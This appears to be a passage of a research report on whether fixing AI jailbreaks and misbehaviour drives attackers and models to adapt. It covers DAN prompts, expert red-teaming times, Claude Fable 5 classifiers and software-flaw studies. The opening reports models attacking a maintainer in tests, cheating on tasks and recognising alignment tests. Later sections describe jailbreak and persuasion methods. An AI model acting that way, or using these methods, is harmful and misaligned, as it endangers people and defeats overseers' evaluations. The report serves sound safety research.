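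The other explanation is that the newer models recognised the test. The possibility of an alignment test came up in Mythos 5's reasoning in only 2% of runs, and far more often in the newer Claude models' reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that they cannot confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about the cause.

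Both could be true. Mythos 5.1 attempted the attack in one of 300 runs. If it recognised 270 of those runs as tests and behaved well in all of them, its attack rate in the other 30 would be about 3%. That is ten times the measured rate but only a twentieth of Mythos 5's. One attack in 30 runs is too few for a reliable estimate, and the share of runs it recognised as tests is unknown.

A model may behave better than usual when it suspects a test of its alignment, but suspecting a simulation may make it behave worse. In the original incident, Mythos 5's reasoning treated the maintainer as a simulated character and used this as a justification for the attack. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning described its surroundings as fabricated in 89% of the simulated exercises, which makes its 32% result hard to interpret.

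Models' awareness of being tested also appears to be growing. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) compares figures that Anthropic obtained by examining its models' internal activity. This awareness shaped a choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of whether it made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

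### Constructed settings and production models

The clearest cases of a model adapting to a fix come from experiments designed to produce them. Ward and colleagues chose what their monitor would miss, and Dubiński and colleagues supplied the harmful examples. The Anthropic study is closer to practice because it used real production tasks, but the researchers selected tasks that were open to cheating and told the model how to cheat. None of these studies documents a released model that learned a hidden cheat because its developer had penalised a visible one.

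Cheating is common in production models. In July 2026 UK AISI reported finding it in all of its tests of hacking ability. Released models also show a gap like the one ordinary safety training left in the Anthropic study. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 directly, it often answered that the attack would harm a real person, but when it resumed the task in the same circumstances, it attacked anyway. Five other released models did this too, although for some the gap nearly disappeared when the researchers worded the question differently.

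Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. They also suspect that training rewarded the model for reasoning its way to whatever conclusion let it finish its task. They call their evidence for this indirect because they could not see how Anthropic had trained the model.

Some of the evidence is more reassuring. In April 2026, UK AISI found that neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, though every model it tested could reliably distinguish the test scenarios from real use when asked. According to Dubiński and colleagues, Anthropic has also used inoculation prompting, one of the remedies from these experiments, in production training.

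## Records of public jailbreaks, expert tests and software bugs

Records of deployed systems are harder to interpret than experiments because attackers, safeguards and models all change at once, but they cover years of real attacks instead of a few simulated rounds. The earliest large record begins soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Users started sharing prompts that asked it to play DAN ("Do Anything Now"), a character with no rules.

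### The "Do Anything Now" prompts

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared on Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and in public datasets between December 2022 and December 2023. They classed 1,405 of these as jailbreaks, relying mainly on users' own labels. Most of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks belonged to amateurs, and 632 shared a jailbreak only once. But 28 accounts kept refining and posting jailbreaks for more than 100 days, and the most active posted 36 over 250 days and quickly adapted them to newer models.

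Shen and colleagues sorted the jailbreaks into 131 groups by similarity of wording. About nine in ten groups had fewer than nine prompts, and these lasted 42 days on average, compared with 208 days for the larger groups. They suggest that users copy and vary a prompt once it proves effective, while most others soon disappear. This is a form of selection, but it would happen even if OpenAI patched nothing.

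The original DAN group lasted 276 days, from January 8 to October 11, 2023. A more elaborate group, which combined the DAN character with other tricks, appeared a month after the first DAN prompt. Its prompts averaged 934 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 426 for the original. Both groups spread for the next eight months, so the elaborate version did not simply replace one that OpenAI had blocked.

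Jailbreaks in general grew longer over the year. Their average length peaked in June, September and November, the months when OpenAI released versions of ChatGPT with stronger security. Longer prompts were not clearly more effective, even though this pattern looks like escalation. The correlation between length and success was only 0.156, which could easily be chance. The newest groups were not necessarily the most effective either.

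To see how OpenAI's changes affected the jailbreaks, Shen and colleagues tried them on three versions of GPT-3.5, the model behind the free ChatGPT. They took five prompts from each of the 11 largest groups and combined each prompt with 390 forbidden questions. They also tested 129 prompts from smaller groups. The table shows how often the model answered.

| Version (2023) | Questions asked directly | Large groups, average | Large groups, best prompt | Small groups, average | Small groups, best prompt |
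|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% | 64.4% | 100% |
| June | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% | 61.4% | 100% |
| November | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% | 16.2% | 86.7% |

The June version hardly changed anything, although jailbreaks were unusually long that month. The November version stopped most of the jailbreaks, but it answered forbidden questions as often as before when users asked without one. Many of these questions were about fairly mild subjects such as legal advice. In November, an attacker who used a well-known jailbreak therefore did worse, on average, than one who used none.

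OpenAI had probably added a safeguard that detected the jailbreaks themselves, because the model refused even a harmless question, such as the sum of 1 and 1, when the researchers attached one of the blocked prompts to it. But the safeguard missed many close variants. Small changes to the wording raised the best prompt's success rate from 47.7% to as much as 85.7%, and the average from 10.3% to as much as 38.8%. That average was still well below the 68.5% of March, so the patch remained partly effective against reworded attacks.

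Three prompts from the smaller groups still worked more than 80% of the time in November. Two of them came from Discord, where much of the sharing is private. Members of one Discord group asked each other to keep their prompts off public sites to avoid detection. That group's prompts took 109 days to reach websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. The public record therefore leaves out some attacks, including any that people are saving for later models.

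Some public jailbreaks also lasted a long time. Five of the prompts worked more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of them had been online for over 240 days.

Shen and colleagues think repeated patching may explain why the original DAN prompts stopped spreading after October 2023. The November safeguard cannot be the reason, since the last of these prompts appeared almost four weeks before its release. OpenAI may have changed ChatGPT in other ways, or users may have lost interest.

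Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, later tested a range of AI products and found that DAN prompts worked less well than before. Storytelling jailbreaks still worked, and every product was vulnerable to some kind of jailbreak. Fixed disguises like DAN have almost stopped working against the newest Claude models. One of the groups from 2023 already relied on fictional worlds, so storytelling is not a new response to these patches, and its survival fits displacement better than escalation.

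### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long a skilled attacker needs to break a new system, which shared prompts cannot show. Its testers look for universal jailbreaks that make a model answer harmful requests almost as well as a similar model without safeguards. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. For requests about biological misuse, an expert needed about 10 minutes to break the earlier system and more than seven hours to break the later one.

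The testers have found a universal jailbreak in every system they have examined. AISI attributes the progress to extra layers of protection, such as safety training, real-time monitoring and faster fixes for universal jailbreaks.

Protection is much weaker outside biology. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of AISI said that jailbreaking one model took about five hours for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Some monitoring models cover only one subject, and subjects with few legitimate uses are easier to block without false positives. Coverage can be uneven even within a subject, and some systems answer certain harmful requests without any jailbreak.

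To check whether greater capability, rather than patching, explains why some models resist attacks better, AISI compared each model's resistance with its score on a test of difficult science questions. It used data from a public contest it ran with the security company Gray Swan AI. Differences in capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). More capable models did slightly better, but not nearly enough to explain a 40-fold difference. A more capable model can even be easier to attack if the weaker model monitoring it cannot understand everything that it can.

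Davies calls expert time "a pretty rough metric". It depends on the tester's skill, tools and luck, as well as on the safeguards. The two tests also measured different kinds of work, because the expert broke the first system with an attack that was already public but had to develop a new one for the second. Without the public attack, breaking the first system might also have taken hours.

A simple model shows how much luck could matter. Suppose a tester is equally likely to succeed in any minute of searching, and two systems are equally hard to break. The chance that the second search takes at least r times as long as the first is:

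1/(1 + r)

Luck alone would make the second search at least three times as long in a quarter of cases. It would produce a rise as large as the one from 10 minutes to seven hours, a factor of 42, only about 2% of the time. Something other than luck probably contributed, but such a large difference between two models is easier to find when there are many models to compare. According to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute had evaluated more than 30 models. It has not published a search time for each.

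AISI also does not name the two systems, so they may come from different developers. Davies said that recent models from different companies took anywhere from 30 minutes to five hours to break, a tenfold gap. If the two developers already differed that much, only about a fourfold improvement would be left for the six months between the releases. The best-defended systems have probably become harder to break, but one pair of systems cannot show how fast safeguards are improving or whether they are still improving.

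CNAS reports that by January 2026, more than 1,700 hours of red teaming and 198,000 attempts had produced no universal jailbreak of one Anthropic defence, although testers found narrower ones. This result may depend on how "universal" is defined, since Cunningham and colleagues counted one universal jailbreak against an Anthropic system of the same type. The 1,700 hours are a total for many testers, so they are not comparable with AISI's seven hours for one successful search. In February 2026, AISI developed a more powerful attack method.

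### Scarcer failures or stronger attacks?

The rise in expert time looks like depletion. A public attack was enough to break the first system, but the second required a new attack, as we would expect if developers had closed the easiest gaps.

Davies is less hopeful after two years of testing. Each time defenders made progress, the team at AISI developed more sophisticated attacks. Davies expects attacks to keep getting more complex, at least in subjects where attackers are determined, and thinks developers are a long way from solving the problem.

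Both accounts could be right. If testers became more skilled between the two tests, seven hours understates how much harder the second system was to break. Attacks can also become more complex on average without anyone inventing a better one. Suppose customers know seven simple ways and three complicated ways to get endings out of the bookshop's assistant. If the staff block the simple ones, only the complicated ones still work.

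The second jailbreak took far more effort to find than the first, but AISI reports that the two performed about equally well, each against the system it was developed for. Testing the second jailbreak on the first system would show whether it was stronger than the first, but not whether the new safeguards had caused the difference.

Figures from other developers show slower progress. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a supplement to the International AI Safety Report, found that reported success rates for prompt injection had fallen slightly over time, but attackers with ten tries still succeeded about half the time. If every try had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 7%.

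Bengio and colleagues also cite a crowd-sourced study that gathered more than 60,000 successful prompt injections, and conclude that attackers routinely find new ways past the safeguards of new models. They see some evidence that defeating safeguards is getting easier relative to building them, which seems to contradict AISI's result. But one of their main examples is a different kind of attack, in which as few as 250 malicious documents in a model's training data can make it misbehave in response to particular prompts.

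They warn that nobody knows how well safeguards work in practice, because models change too quickly for realistic tests and systematic data collection. Since every safeguard has weaknesses, developers increasingly use several at once.

### Did bugs in software become rarer?

Software has a much longer record. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), Rescorla asked whether finding and fixing flaws was making programs safer. If it was, people should have found fewer new flaws in a given version as it aged. Rescorla looked for this decline in four operating systems.

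| System | Known flaws | Change in flaws found per quarter, each quarter | Probability of a trend this large by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows NT 4.0 | 111 | +0.06 | 59% |
| Solaris 2.5.1 | 106 | −0.07 | 17% |
| FreeBSD 4.0 | 39 | −0.31 | 17% |
| Red Hat Linux 7.0 | 51 | −0.63 | 17% |

None of these trends was statistically significant. Rescorla also grouped flaws from many programs by the year they entered the code, and found a clear decline in the rate of discovery only for those from 1999. He concluded that the data could not rule out a constant rate. With so few flaws per system, a modest decline would have been hard to detect.

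Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine* (2006), repeated the test with better data on OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put security first. They traced each flaw through the source code to find when it first appeared, so they could separate flaws in the original code from those that came with later changes.

Over seven and a half years and 15 versions, people reported 140 flaws, of which 87 were already in the first version studied. Reports of these original flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, a statistically significant decline. A fitted model estimated a rate of one report every 20 days at the start and one every 42 days at the end. It also estimated that people had found 67.6% of the original flaws, which would leave about 42 undiscovered.

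This is good evidence of depletion, but the process was slow. People took at least 2.6 years to report half of the original flaws. Ozment and Schechter could not measure how hard people were looking, so some of the decline may reflect waning interest. Only one of the seven statistical models they tried fitted the data acceptably, so the estimate of 42 remaining flaws is uncertain.

After researchers found the Heartbleed flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL, its developers worked much harder on security and had found and fixed 91 flaws by the end of 2016. *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (2020) concludes that a low number of known flaws may only mean that nobody has looked carefully. The same may be true of an AI system with few reported jailbreaks.

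Later work supports the finding about OpenBSD. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD record to 22 years and added nine years of data on Firefox. Both became more secure with time, although newer developers did not necessarily write safer code. But XRDS's *Measuring the Occurrence of Security Bugs through Software Evolution* found no general trend across many projects. Some improved markedly and others got worse, so the OpenBSD finding does not apply to software in general.

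Even when the flaws that one set of tools can find are running low, a better tool may find many more. Firefox had been getting safer for years before Claude Mythos Preview found 271 flaws in it.

### How a patched program differs from a retrained model

At least 61% of the code in the last version of OpenBSD that Ozment and Schechter studied had not changed since the first, so a fix to that code could last for years. New code also brought new flaws, with 33 reported per million new or altered lines in the version after the first, compared with 8.6 per million lines in the original code. Part of the difference may be that the new code included security features, which attract extra scrutiny.

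A language model has no equivalent of untouched lines of code, so a fix in one version may not survive in the next unless the developer trains on the old attacks again and tests for them, as Sangfor did. But some behaviour does carry over. The three versions of GPT-3.5 answered almost exactly the same share of forbidden questions when users asked directly, although their resistance to jailbreaks changed sharply.

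An AI system most resembles OpenBSD's original code between major releases, when the main model stays the same and the developer patches only the safeguards around it. Depletion of flaws is most plausible then, but the time between releases is short. OpenAI released the three versions of GPT-3.5 within about eight months, far less than the 2.6 years it took people to report half of OpenBSD's original flaws. Automated red teams search much faster than people did in 2005, which may make up for some of the difference.

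Companies that run a model on their own servers have one clear advantage over software makers. Rescorla pointed out that publishing a flaw along with its fix can do harm, because attackers learn of the flaw while many users have yet to install the fix. Let C<sub>pub</sub> be the damage from attacks after publication, C<sub>priv</sub> the damage from earlier, secret attacks, and p the chance that an attacker would otherwise have found the flaw independently. Publishing reduces the expected damage only if:

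p·(C<sub>priv</sub> + C<sub>pub</sub>) > C<sub>pub</sub>

If secret attacks would do a quarter as much damage as public ones, publishing is worthwhile only if p exceeds 80%. But a company can patch a chatbot for all its users at once, so a jailbreak that it fixes before publication should do little damage afterwards. If public attacks would do only a tenth as much damage as secret ones, the threshold falls to about 9%. This advantage disappears if the company never fixes the jailbreak.

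### Jailbreaks that nobody fixed

A security researcher says this happened with Claude. In July 2026, the researcher and colleagues from Carnegie Mellon University's CERT, a computer security team, described seven jailbreaks, according to iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news report that links to an article in IEEE Spectrum magazine. Two of the jailbreaks worked on Claude. The researcher reported both to Anthropic, which marked them "resolved".

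The researcher tried one of them again a few days before Anthropic's stock market launch, and exactly the same prompts still worked. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) dates the launch to November 19. The researcher also says Anthropic did not reply to emails about the problem, and that even a basic list of blocked phrases would have stopped the attack.

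The jailbreak, called Inception, relies on fictional scenarios and was already known before July. CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) had warned in April 2025 that a jailbreak of that name affected several AI services. Attackers who used it in November 2026 therefore needed only what had been public for almost 19 months.

If the researcher's account is right, the Inception prompts had not changed, so adaptation to a patch does not explain why they still worked. Anthropic may have closed the report without fixing the problem, perhaps because it considered the jailbreak minor. Or it may have fixed the problem in one model and let it return in a later one, which would be a regression. Running the same prompts on saved copies of each Claude model since July would show which happened.

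Other failures also persist because they were never patched. Shen and colleagues reported their findings to four model developers in 2023, but only one had acknowledged the report by the time they submitted their paper. AISI notes that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, cannot patch weaknesses in copies that other people already hold. A count of working jailbreaks that includes such cases will overstate how many failures have survived attempted fixes.

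## Two successive Claude releases: what was fixed and what got worse

Anthropic has documented its fixes to Claude Fable 5 in unusual detail, and an outside researcher has attacked both that model and its successor, Fable 5.1. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 in June 2026 after a report by Amazon researchers led to US export controls. It restored the model on July 1 with a new safety classifier. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported the general release of Fable 5.1 on September 1.

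### The dispute over the June bypass

The government's directive cited national security but did not describe the threat, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. Officials had given the company only verbal evidence of a jailbreak.

Even a small gap in Fable 5's safeguards could have worried officials. Fable 5 is the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic released Mythos 5 only to a small group of trusted partners and relied on Fable 5's safeguards to keep that ability from the general public.

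Anthropic replied that the flaws shown in the demonstration it had reviewed were minor and already known. Testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. The company argued that every safeguard in the industry has narrow weaknesses, and that if a government recalled models over them, it would stop nearly all new releases.

Anthropic found that weaker models could match the answers in the Amazon report, which is good evidence that those answers gave attackers nothing new. The government may have cared more about what the same technique could have produced on harder targets, and the finding is weaker evidence about that.

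The government lifted the controls once the fix was ready. *Fables return and fallout* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote on June 26 that negotiations had made "significant progress". The controls ended four days later. Paubox's *Commerce Department lifts export controls on two Anthropic AI models* quotes him as saying the department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". The approval shows that the new safeguards satisfied officials, though they may still have considered the original jailbreak serious.

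### The safety margin

Anthropic's main argument that the jailbreak was minor is based on how it sets its classifiers. It makes them block some probably harmless requests so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It calls this buffer the safety margin and made it much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

For hacking, Anthropic sorts requests into four categories:

| Category | Example | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
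|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Building ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Developing a working exploit | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding a flaw that other tools can also find | Allow many, but block a large share as a precaution |
| Benign | Debugging, or fixing a known flaw | Allow, with some blocked by mistake |

The bookshop could do the same by having its assistant refuse every question about a novel's last three chapters. A customer who learns where the final chapter is set has got past the safeguard but still doesn't know who the murderer is.

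Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak because it reaches only the safety margin. The company is more concerned about narrow harmful jailbreaks, which each get one kind of dangerous help from the model, and most concerned about universal ones. By June 30, it considered every reported jailbreak of Fable 5 minor.

A wide margin therefore makes jailbreak counts misleading. If the bookshop's staff extend the ban from the last three chapters to the last ten, customers have more ways to break the rules, and reported jailbreaks may rise even as endings become harder to get. A developer that widened its margin after every incident could seem to be causing more jailbreaks while the dangerous ones became rarer.

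### Sending blocked requests to a weaker model

Fable 5 passes blocked requests to a fallback model, Claude Opus 4.8 for hacking and Opus 5 for biology. Since the user still gets an answer, a false positive does less harm than if the request simply failed, and the developer can set a wider margin. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes early Anthropic data showing no fallback in more than 95% of sessions.

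The fallback leaves intact the ability that the safeguard is meant to control. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* points out that Fable 5 can still find the flaws in the Amazon report. The new classifier recognises the request and sends it elsewhere. Anyone who gets a similar request past the classifier still reaches the stronger model, so the patch's lasting value depends on how many variants the classifier recognises.

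### Grading the jailbreak

Anthropic published its draft severity scale after the dispute. The scale would probably give the Amazon jailbreak the lowest grade, CJS-0, because Anthropic says the jailbreak added nothing beyond existing tools.

That result depends on whether the answers in a report show everything the technique can do. The draft partly allows for this, because Anthropic treats the calculated grade as a minimum that assessors may raise but never lower. They might raise it if a jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with other unfixed ones, or if it exploits a basic ability of the model that will take a long time to patch.

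The last of these is directly relevant to whether patching breeds harder failures. If each fix left behind jailbreaks that were harder to repair, assessors would probably invoke that exception increasingly often. Anthropic could test for this by publishing how long each jailbreak took to repair, along with its grade.

### Loosening the safeguards again

Wide safety margins rarely last, because they also block ordinary users' harmless requests. According to Paubox, security professionals had complained that Fable 5 blocked routine defensive work. The July classifier blocked harmless coding requests even more often. *Fables return and fallout* reports that some users thought the model performed worse in the days after its return. More frequent fallbacks to Opus 4.8 could explain that impression, but so could other changes.

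Anthropic had planned from the start to loosen the biology safeguards. It says it could either release Fable 5 with a very broad biology classifier or delay the model for weeks or months while improving the classifier. It chose to release the model and narrowed the classifier on August 7. Questions about symptoms or lab results now usually reach Fable 5. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, so Fable 5 remains unsuitable for professional drug research.

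The safeguards against hacking are looser in Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* estimates that they step in about 60% less often per session in Claude Code, its programming tool, than the previous safeguards on Fable 5 did. Part of the drop comes from a rule change that lets Fable 5.1 search source code for vulnerabilities, though it still may not write exploits for them.

In June, getting Fable 5 to identify vulnerabilities was part of the jailbreak that led to the suspension. By September, users could openly ask its successor to do this. A type of failure can therefore disappear from a developer's records because the developer now permits the behaviour, even if the model is just as able and willing to do it as before.

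In hacking, the available tests show little sign that looser safeguards also let old attacks work again. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the new models describes an automated attacker that can call the protected model up to 400 times per task. Fable 5.1 resisted it about as well as Fable 5 did. The testing company Gray Swan ran its own automated attacker on 100 harmful and 100 ambiguous questions and got useful information for only two of the ambiguous ones.

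Another company, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours testing Fable 5.1 and sent more than 6,500 requests. It found no universal jailbreak and got no complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions, its testers got a working exploit with help from a second, less capable model. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have produced comparable results on their own. If so, the safeguards encouraged displacement by giving attackers a reason to move to other models.

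Fewer false positives and steady resistance to attack suggest that the classifier became better at telling the two kinds of request apart. But Anthropic ran or commissioned these tests, and they cover only hacking.

### Three models under the same attacks

The broadest outside comparison is *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence. It tested Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. It first appeared in June 2026, and a later revision added Fable 5.1.

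A separate language model wrote the attacks. An automated scorer flagged answers that looked harmful, and five judge models from different companies then reviewed them. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of the five judged the answer harmful.

All three models faced adaptive search attacks, which revise their attempts in response to the model's replies, and one-shot persuasion attacks, which rewrite the request once without feedback. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 also faced static disguises, which alter a request in a fixed way.

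| Attack success rate | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Search and persuasion combined | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Static disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |

Static disguises had almost stopped working, despite nearly 47,000 attempts on each model. This fits the decline of the "Do Anything Now" prompts and suggests that developers can largely block a family of attacks whose methods don't change.

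The other two types of attack became less successful between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, then more successful with Fable 5.1. Persuasion changed the most, rising from 33 successes to 597 in the same number of attempts, which is far too large an increase to be due to chance.

Fable 5 had the lowest success rate whether Franco required one judge to agree or all five, and the gap between it and Fable 5.1 grew from 2.2-fold to 5-fold as the rule became stricter. The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 is less stable, with Opus 4.8 slightly worse if one or two judges are enough.

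Nobody has checked the judges' decisions by hand on a large scale. In a small sample of persuasion attacks on Fable 5.1, about a fifth of the confirmed answers began like a refusal or a warning. Most of these went on to supply the harmful content, which a judge that read only the opening lines would have missed.

### Child safety improved against only one attack

Fable 5.1 did improve on child-safety requests, whose success rate under adaptive search fell by 46%, from 10.17% for Fable 5 (76 successes) to 5.49% (41 successes). Franco takes this as evidence that targeted repairs work, but in places incorrectly describes it as a fall of more than half.

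Successful persuasion attacks on child-safety requests rose from 1 to 34, which almost cancelled out the gain and left the total for both attacks at 75, down from 77. Anthropic also found no improvement in its tests of longer conversations about child safety. Without extra instructions, Fable 5 responded appropriately 88% of the time and Fable 5.1 84%, a difference within the margin of error. These results don't identify a specific repair that could have caused the fall in successful search attacks.

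### More answers or weaker resistance?

A model that answers more requests gives attackers more chances to succeed. Fable 5 answered 56.1% of the search and persuasion attempts, Fable 5.1 answered 76.4%, and Opus 4.8 answered 91.0%. Franco therefore also calculated success rates among answered attempts alone.

| Success rate among answered attempts | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
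| Adaptive search | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

Much of Fable 5's advantage under search came from answering less often. The published rates imply that Fable 5 answered about 52% of search attempts and Fable 5.1 about 72%. If Fable 5 had answered as often as Fable 5.1, and the same share of its answers had been harmful, search would have succeeded about 7.1% of the time. The difference in answer rates therefore accounts for a little over half of the rise from 5.02% for Fable 5 to 8.75% for Fable 5.1.

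The same calculation for persuasion gives about 0.55%, far below the 7.63% that Franco measured. Fable 5.1's greater willingness to answer therefore does not explain the rise in persuasion. The answers it gave were also harmful almost 14 times as often.

### A different attacker in the second round

A more serious problem with the comparison is that Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months after the other two models and replaced the model that wrote the attacks, because it was no longer the strongest available. Better attacks may therefore explain part of the rise.

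Franco gives three reasons to think this does not explain the whole difference. First, the two attacking models are similar in size and come from the same family. Second, a stronger attacker should not have made child-safety attacks less successful. Third, it should have improved search and persuasion by about the same amount, but the gap between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 was much larger for persuasion. The paper even gives the gap under search as exactly zero among answered attempts, but the study's figures are 9.74% and 12.07%.

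The argument from equal improvement is also doubtful because one-shot persuasion depends on a single piece of writing, while search gives a poor writer more chances. By the repeated-tries formula, raising the success rate per try from 0.5% to 5% makes overall success ten times as likely with one try, but less than six times as likely with 30. Better writing could therefore help persuasion more than search, though probably not by enough to explain the entire difference.

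A second change weakens the child-safety argument. Franco replaced the scorer that guides the search attack and decides which answers reach the judges. The judges confirmed 59.9% of the answers flagged in the search on Fable 5 and 93.8% of those flagged on Fable 5.1. The new scorer may have flagged only the clearest cases and missed others, which would make Fable 5.1 look safer under search than it was. The scorer for persuasion did not change, so this problem does not affect the larger result.

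Franco acknowledges that attacking Fable 5 again with the newer model would settle the matter. Replaying the old persuasion attacks on Fable 5.1 would also help. Since these attacks don't depend on the target's replies, researchers can reuse them word for word, as in a time-shift test. If they work much better than they did on Fable 5, the model has become easier to persuade; otherwise, the attacker has improved.

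### Were the deployed safeguards active?

It is unclear how much of Anthropic's protection the attacks had to overcome. Franco reached the models through a hosted service that passes requests to them, and did not simulate production safeguards such as system prompts, output filters and monitoring. The study does not establish whether Anthropic's own classifiers were running behind that service.

Classifiers that block requests could explain some of the results. Hacking attacks succeeded 9.24% of the time against Opus 4.8, but only 0.28% against Fable 5 and 1.17% against Fable 5.1. Fable 5's many empty replies could also have come from a classifier. But a model trained to refuse such requests might produce the same pattern, and Franco does not separate refusals from blocked requests.

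Fable 5 was available to the public for only about three days in June, the month the study first appeared, so Franco probably attacked it before the July classifier existed. In that case, the comparison includes the July patch, the looser biology safeguards and the release of a new model, so it cannot isolate the effect of any of them.

### Anthropic's own evidence of a regression

Anthropic also found, in separate tests without Franco's attackers, that the new model handled some harmful requests less well. The company sent each model direct requests for harmful help in seven languages. Without a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the share of responses that facilitated harm rose from 3.06% for Fable 5 to 5.33% for Fable 5.1. Anthropic graded strictly, counting as harmful some answers that discouraged the activity but still gave practical detail.

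Its policy experts also found the new model somewhat more susceptible than Mythos 5 to framings that made a harmful request seem legitimate. This finding resembles the weakness to persuasion that Franco measured and makes it more likely that at least part of the rise is real.

The regression on direct requests almost disappeared on Anthropic's website, where a system prompt adds safety instructions. The share of harmful responses there was 0.46% for Fable 5 and 0.47% for Fable 5.1. People who use the model on the website may therefore see little change, while companies that build products on it without similar instructions could see a larger one.

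### Did a fix cause it?

The July classifier is an unlikely cause. It doesn't change the main model's weights, and Anthropic designed it to recognise requests about hacking, while persuasion attacks gained most in other areas. Their success rate on criminal and economic requests rose from 0.5% to 15.7%. The narrower biology classifier is an unlikely cause for the same reason.

Training Fable 5.1 is a better candidate because it produced new weights. An effort to reduce needless refusals could have made the model too willing to accept a plausible excuse, which would be a regression caused by a fix. Refusals of harmless but sensitive requests did fall on Anthropic's website, from 0.59% to 0.34%. But without a system prompt, Fable 5 had refused only 0.01% of them, so there was hardly anything to correct.

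New training data or changes meant to improve the model's abilities could have had the same effect. Anthropic does not identify a cause. To find one, it would have to train versions of Fable 5.1 with and without each suspected change and run the same attacks on all of them.

The evidence therefore supports a regression between releases but does not show that a patch caused it. It is also poor evidence of escalation, because persuasion was already a known type of attack and nothing suggests that Anthropic's fixes led anyone to make it stronger. Franco chose the newer attacking model because better models had become available.

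### Pausing new releases

In November 2026 Anthropic decided to pause the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes the aim as ensuring that safety and security keep up with development.

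Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said no specific incident prompted the delay (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). He could extend it if safety and security have not improved enough by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

This is the opposite of what Anthropic did with Fable 5's biology safeguards, when it released the model first and refined the classifier afterwards. During the pause, users will not face a new model's unfamiliar weaknesses, but changes to the existing safeguards could still cause regressions.

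The pause also makes depletion easier to measure. In OpenBSD, flaws became rarer in code that stayed the same for years, whereas Anthropic replaced Fable 5 after less than three months. If Anthropic now keeps patching one model for longer, it can record how many hours testers need to find each new jailbreak. Attackers will have more time to learn that model's weaknesses, so a steady rise in those hours would be strong evidence that the fixes were leaving fewer jailbreaks to find.

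## Refuges in farming and medicine, and whether AI has a counterpart

Developers usually try to fix every dangerous failure they find. Farmers and doctors who face resistance sometimes treat less than they could, because treating everything would leave only resistant survivors. If attackers adapt as insects do, AI developers might also benefit from leaving some failures unfixed.

The best-studied case is Bt crops, which have added genes from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis*. With these genes, the plants make proteins that kill certain insects but don't harm people. *Molecular Genetic Basis of Lab- and Field-Selected Bt Resistance in Pink Bollworm* (Fabrick, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports that Bt varieties made up 77% of the cotton planted worldwide in 2019, so the insects that eat cotton are under strong selection pressure.

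### How a high dose and a refuge work together

Many countries tell farmers to plant a refuge of ordinary plants near the Bt crop. The strategy depends on how insects inherit resistance. An insect has two copies of each gene, one from each parent, and resistance is recessive if only insects with two resistant copies survive the toxin.

When resistance is rare, almost all insects that carry a resistant copy of the gene have only one. A high dose kills these insects along with the fully susceptible ones. The few insects with two copies survive, but most of them mate with the far more numerous susceptible insects from the refuge. Their offspring each inherit one resistant copy and die on the Bt crop.

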